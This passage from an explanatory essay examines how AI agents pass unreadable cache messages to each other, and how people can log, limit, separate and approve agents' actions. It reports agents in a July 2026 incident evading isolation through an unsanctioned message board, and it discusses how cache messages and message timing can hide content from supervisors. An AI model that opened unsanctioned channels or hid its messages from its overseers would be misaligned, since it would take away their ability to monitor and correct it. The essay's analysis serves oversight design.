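Later experiments measured the gains from sending caches. In LatentMAS, an agent reasons in vectors without turning them into words, then passes its whole cache to another copy of the same model. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) reports results for LatentMAS and introduces CacheBack, which fits the message to the receiver's question. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a small translator between models and sends only a summary of what the receiver lacks. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) presents CacheFuse,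 which blends the caches of different models without extra training.

| Method | Speed compared with text messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 4.0 to 4.3 times as fast | 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points above text |
| CacheBack, questions that draw on many documents | 1.3 to 8.0 times as fast | 7.3 to 20.7 points above text |
| CacheBack, questions about long texts | 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast | 9.3 to 14.7 points above text |
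| Latent Cache Flow | 8.5 times as fast | 23% improvement in exactly correct answers over text |
| CacheFuse | Up to 12.2 times as fast to the first output | Up to 8.6 points above a single model; no comparison with text |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and tests, and each team had an interest in its own method doing well. Rossi and colleagues also describe their experiments as early. But several groups found gains over text, and the gains don't depend on identical models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), for example, connects different models. Its method beat text in all six pairs of models on three tests in which both models had the context. When the receiver lacked the context, the method beat both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

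Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of a message, because extra internal data might improve its answers in some general way, as a second attempt might. *Draft-KV* therefore tests whether accuracy depends on which cache the receiver gets. If a receiver did equally well with a cache from an unrelated question, the improvement could not have come from the sender's information.

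A supervisor who intercepts a cache sees about a billion bits of unreadable numbers. *Draft-KV* offers a partial solution because it trains the system to reconstruct text from the messages. A supervisor could read this text, but it may omit part of what influences the receiver. A fluent translation that leaves out one important instruction could be more misleading than the raw numbers, because the supervisor would have no reason to look further.

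### Logs, readable messages, rate limits and separation

Agents may also communicate over links that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

A log can cover only the links that its designer knows about, and it is reliable only if the agents can't alter it. A log of text messages takes little space. A thousand agents that each send a 500-word message every minute produce about 4.3 billion bytes a day, which would fit on a phone. Reading their messages as they arrive would take 2,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute.

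Checking a random 1% of messages makes the work manageable but can miss a short exchange. If ten messages reveal a problem, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, rising to over 99% if 500 messages do. Software can check every message instead, but these agents send 1.44 million a day. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one harmless message in a thousand, people would have about 1,440 false alarms to examine each day, a full day's work for three people at a minute per alarm. Logs may also contain customers' private data, which then needs protection.

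A developer who requires readable messages gives up the gains in the table. A task that takes ten seconds with caches might take 40 or 80 with text. That delay may be reasonable before an agent spends money or changes a customer's records, but less so when a group of agents is only searching documents. A developer could allow caches within the group and require text whenever the group requests an action outside it.

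The group could also send a written summary with each cache, but the summary might not match the cache. To check, a developer could give the text alone to a copy of the receiver and see whether it acts the same way. Even when agents use only text, they may develop abbreviations that people misunderstand, or leave out the reason for a request.

A stricter option is to permit only a short list of messages, like the advisories that collision-avoidance units exchange. A choice among sixteen messages carries only four bits, which leaves little room for hidden content, but the list also prevents agents from describing anything the designer did not foresee. The timing of a message can also carry information, as in event-triggered control, so agents could still hide some content.

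Limiting how often agents can send messages gives people more time to catch errors. Suppose one agent makes an error, and at each step every agent that has the error passes it to one more. The number of agents affected doubles at each step and passes 1,000 after ten steps. If agents can send one message a second, the error reaches 1,000 agents in about ten seconds. At one message a minute it takes about ten minutes, which might be long enough for a person to notice and intervene. However, the limit also slows corrections and useful work.

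An automatic pause delays the machines less, because it slows them only when something looks wrong. But it works only if the machines can safely do nothing during the pause. A market can close for five seconds, but at Überlingen both aircraft would have kept moving, and five seconds would have used up a seventh of the time between the advisories and the collision.

Separating agents limits how far an error can spread. If a thousand agents work in groups of ten with no links between groups, a false message can reach at most ten of them. After the July case, OpenAI announced more isolated environments and tighter limits on internet access, along with more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. But separated groups may have to repeat each other's work, and they can't correct each other's mistakes or coordinate their actions. Without a link between them, for example, the collision-avoidance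 units on two aircraft might both advise a climb.

Machines without a communication link can still affect each other through their surroundings. The trading programs in the Flash Crash did not need to send each other messages, because each reacted to prices and volumes that the others had changed. AI agents that edit the same files or bid for the same goods can interact the same way. Their supervisor has to watch the files and prices as well as the messages.

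## Do more capable AI agents need less contact with people, or more?

People have four kinds of contact with an AI agent they supervise: they specify its task, approve its steps, answer its questions and check its results. Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to move ten years of customer records into a new database. The owner specifies which records to keep, approves the command that deletes the old tables, answers a question about which of a customer's two addresses is current, and checks some of the new records against the old ones.

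A more capable agent may need less contact of one kind and more of another, because each kind depends on something different. The agent needs more approvals when it takes more actions, and it asks more questions when there are more points it can't settle alone. The owner spends longer specifying the task when they want things the agent couldn't guess, and longer checking the work when the agent produces more.

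### Approving every step

An agent that acts every five seconds takes 5,760 actions in eight hours. If a person spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the review takes 16 hours. If the agent also has to wait for each approval, the eight hours of work take 24.

Reviewing a random 1% of the actions takes about ten minutes, but if only one action is harmful, the sample will probably miss it. The same is true of sampling messages between agents.

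A better choice is to review only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent in the example takes about 46 irreversible actions a day, which a person could review in under an hour at a minute each. But something has to recognise these actions before they happen, and the 0.8% estimate came from an AI model that saw only part of each situation.

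Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% acceptance rate doesn't measure how attentive people are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 70 of them. A user who reads every request and refuses those 70 accepts 930, as does one who refuses 70 at random, but the second user lets through about 65 of the bad requests. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and count how many each user catches.

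The figure does show that most requests interrupted the user without changing what the agent did. Under the ask-or-act rule, these requests were worth making only if the actions users refused would have done enough damage to justify all the interruptions. A second AI model can screen actions in the user's place, but Anthropic's model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

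### From approving to watching

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

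Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. In effect, they move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). This saves a lot of time but protects less against fast mistakes. If a person takes 15 seconds to notice a problem and press stop, an agent that acts every 5 seconds will have taken three more actions by then.

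The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful watching than it seems. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks for permission, and a refusal doesn't count as an interruption. A user who has turned off permission requests can only interrupt. The combined number of refusals and interruptions may therefore have fallen even though interruptions rose. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

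The comparison has other limits. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Nearly all of this work was programming, where people can test the result before they release it.

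Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, with Claude judging the successes. Interventions per day may not have fallen, because if each person ran 64% more sessions a day, they would intervene as often as before.

The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, while the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Turn length measures roughly the same thing as activity time in the robot experiments, so it depends on both how long the agent could work and how long people leave it alone. Newer models may already have changed these figures.

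Agents that can do long tasks still take direction from people. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher that the company hopes to build by March 2028 is also meant to work under human supervision. Human direction could mean anything from a single instruction to constant correction, so the term doesn't show how much of people's time these tasks take.

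### What agents ask about

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for half a million stops. The last column below is a judgement about each reason and does not come from the data.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Would a more capable agent still stop? |
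|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Yes, if the choice depends on what the user prefers |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Less often, if it can run the tests itself |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Less often, but it can't always guess what the user meant |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | Yes, because a person has to grant them |
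| To get approval before acting | 11% | Yes, wherever the user wants to keep the decision |

As an agent becomes more capable, its need to ask how to do the work falls faster than its need to ask what the person wants, as with the kitchen robot and its two bowls.

Whether more capable agents need less total contact with people depends on the tasks people choose. If people give a better agent harder work, it may ask as many questions as before. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, so asking many questions doesn't prove that an agent has good judgement.

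Agents ask more questions on complex tasks, but people are involved in a smaller share of their actions. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that a complex task has too many steps for anyone to approve them all. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

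### Deciding what the agent should do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It separates planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. One message from a person led to about ten actions by the agent.

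A message from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a message from a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, while sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge did so 28% to 33% of the time.

Users who know the subject therefore seem to get more work out of each instruction. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. More output also takes longer to read. At 250 words a minute, 600 words take about two and a half minutes and 3,200 take nearly 13.

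Even an agent that could work out everything else by itself would need a person to tell it what they want. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what people want. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), models N participants, some people and some AI systems, who have to agree about M objectives. Each objective scores every possible situation between 0 and 1. For the shop, one objective might score how well a plan protects customers' privacy, and another how complete the records will be.

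The participants start with different beliefs about how likely each situation is, and each has some private information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, for every objective, the scores that any two of them expect differ by at most a small amount ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, whatever method they use, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

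M × N² × log(1/ε).

A rough way to understand the formula is to start with one objective and two participants. Stating a score to within 0.01 takes about seven bits, because there are about a hundred distinguishable values. If the objectives are unrelated, agreement on one doesn't help with the next, so M objectives take M times as many bits. With N participants, the number of pairs that have to agree grows roughly with N².

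| Participants | Objectives | Allowed difference in scores | M × N² × log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 266 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0001 | 532 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 26,600 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.01 | 26,600 |

The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful. Greater precision adds few bits, but a hundred times as many objectives require a hundred times as many bits, as do ten times as many participants. If the AI systems have to agree only with one person and not with each other, far fewer pairs have to agree, so the number of objectives is probably the more serious problem.

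One broad class of methods requires much more communication. In these methods, no single message changes anyone's beliefs abruptly, and the participants first work out a shared set of starting beliefs. The number of bits grows in proportion to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. Twenty yes-or-no facts make D about a million. With that many situations, two participants, ten objectives and a ν of 0.5, the expression rises from 266 to about 21 million. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a person conveying 10 bits per second, the estimate for human behaviour mentioned earlier, would need 24 days.

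The general bound holds even if every participant reasons perfectly, has unlimited computing power and sends messages without errors, so a more intelligent agent needs just as many bits in the worst case. Participants with limited computing power do worse, especially with rare events. If two of them disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they may need about a million samples to discover the disagreement.

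### Do the bounds apply to ordinary supervision?

The theorem proves that some sets of objectives and beliefs require this much communication, though everyday tasks may require less. A language model needs to know that shops don't want to lose their customers' records, but it learned this from human writing during training, so the owner doesn't have to spend time explaining it. A supervisor has to specify less to a model that has learned more about what people usually want.

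In Nayebi's analysis, once the participants share their starting beliefs, the number of messages they still need also stops depending on D, the number of situations. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) avoids the problem by having participants respond to each other with the actions they would choose. The number of rounds they need to agree grows with 1/(εδ), however many dimensions their beliefs have. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred rounds. This result doesn't contradict Nayebi's general bound, because it counts rounds instead of bits and doesn't cover many separate objectives.

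The model also assumes that people reason by the rules of probability, which they don't. Nayebi replies that the model is deliberately a best case, and that errors, noise and dishonesty can make agreement harder. This is a good reply if supervision requires agreement, but often it doesn't. The shop owner can forbid the agent to delete anything, limit what it spends and keep a backup, without sharing its expectations about any customer. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the owner and the agent may both believe that a faulty backup works.

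Nayebi's practical advice, which fits this objection, is to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. The bounds are therefore more useful as a warning against trying to specify everything than as an estimate of how long an owner must spend giving instructions. They also suggest why more capable agents could need more specification, since people will probably give them broader jobs with more objectives and possible situations.

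### Checking work that nobody watched

People still need to check an agent's work after giving it clear instructions, and the more it produces, the more they have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

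| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If the percentages in the table have the same starting point as that total, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were later 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

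The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of time for careful review.

Reviewers also did not seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The fall in human review therefore seems to come from the number of changes, not from a lower standard for AI's work.

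He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have found few serious faults, or AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and these measures miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

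The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues more cautiously estimate that AI raised each developer's output to about 1.5 times its previous level, rather than doubling it. Even so, the people who reviewed the work did have more of it to review.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI involvement. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive contributors may have caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI tool together were closed without any explicit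 review. Both studies depend on detecting AI involvement, which developers don't always disclose.

### Which contacts shrink and which grow

A more reliable agent doesn't necessarily need less checking. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a week, one of them faulty, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. Finding the fault takes up to 8 hours 20 minutes. If a better agent makes one faulty change in 500 but produces 500 changes a week, there is still one fault a week, and finding it takes up to 41 hours 40 minutes. The reviewer also has to stay alert through about five times as many good changes.

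The table extends this to all four kinds of contact, with illustrative figures for a programmer with one agent. The more capable agent does larger jobs, needs approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and asks fewer questions per change.

| Contact | Earlier agent, 10 changes a day | More capable agent, 40 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 10 jobs × 6 min = 60 min | 10 jobs × 10 min = 100 min |
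| Approving | 200 actions × 6 s = 20 min | 20 actions × 30 s = 10 min |
| Answering | 20 questions × 2 min = 40 min | 30 questions × 2 min = 60 min |
| Checking | 10 changes × 15 min = 150 min | 40 changes × 15 min = 600 min |
| Total | 4 h 30 min | 12 h 50 min |

Contact per change falls from 27 minutes to about 19. If the programmer still wanted only ten changes a day, the better agent would save more than an hour. But contact for 40 changes would take longer than a working day. In eight hours, the programmer would have 310 minutes left for checking, enough to check about half the changes properly or spend half the usual time on each. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study did some of both.

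Approvals will most likely shrink the most, because people can replace most of them with limits on what the agent may do. Questions about technical details should also become rarer. Specifying the work will probably take more time per job but less per action. Checking grows with output unless people have good reason to check a smaller share of it. If the programmer in the table could safely check one change in four, the total would fall to 5 hours 20 minutes, not much more than with the earlier agent.

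To find out whether more capable agents can safely have less contact with people, someone has to keep thoroughly checking a sample of the agents' work and recording the results. When a new model replaces the old one, someone has to restart at least part of that record.

The effort of checking also differs between fields. A programmer can run thousands of automatic tests in minutes, so they may need to look only at the failures and anything the tests don't cover. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A lawyer who has to read every case an agent cites may save little time by having the agent write the argument. In such work, a more capable agent could produce far more than anyone can responsibly use, even if it never asks a question.
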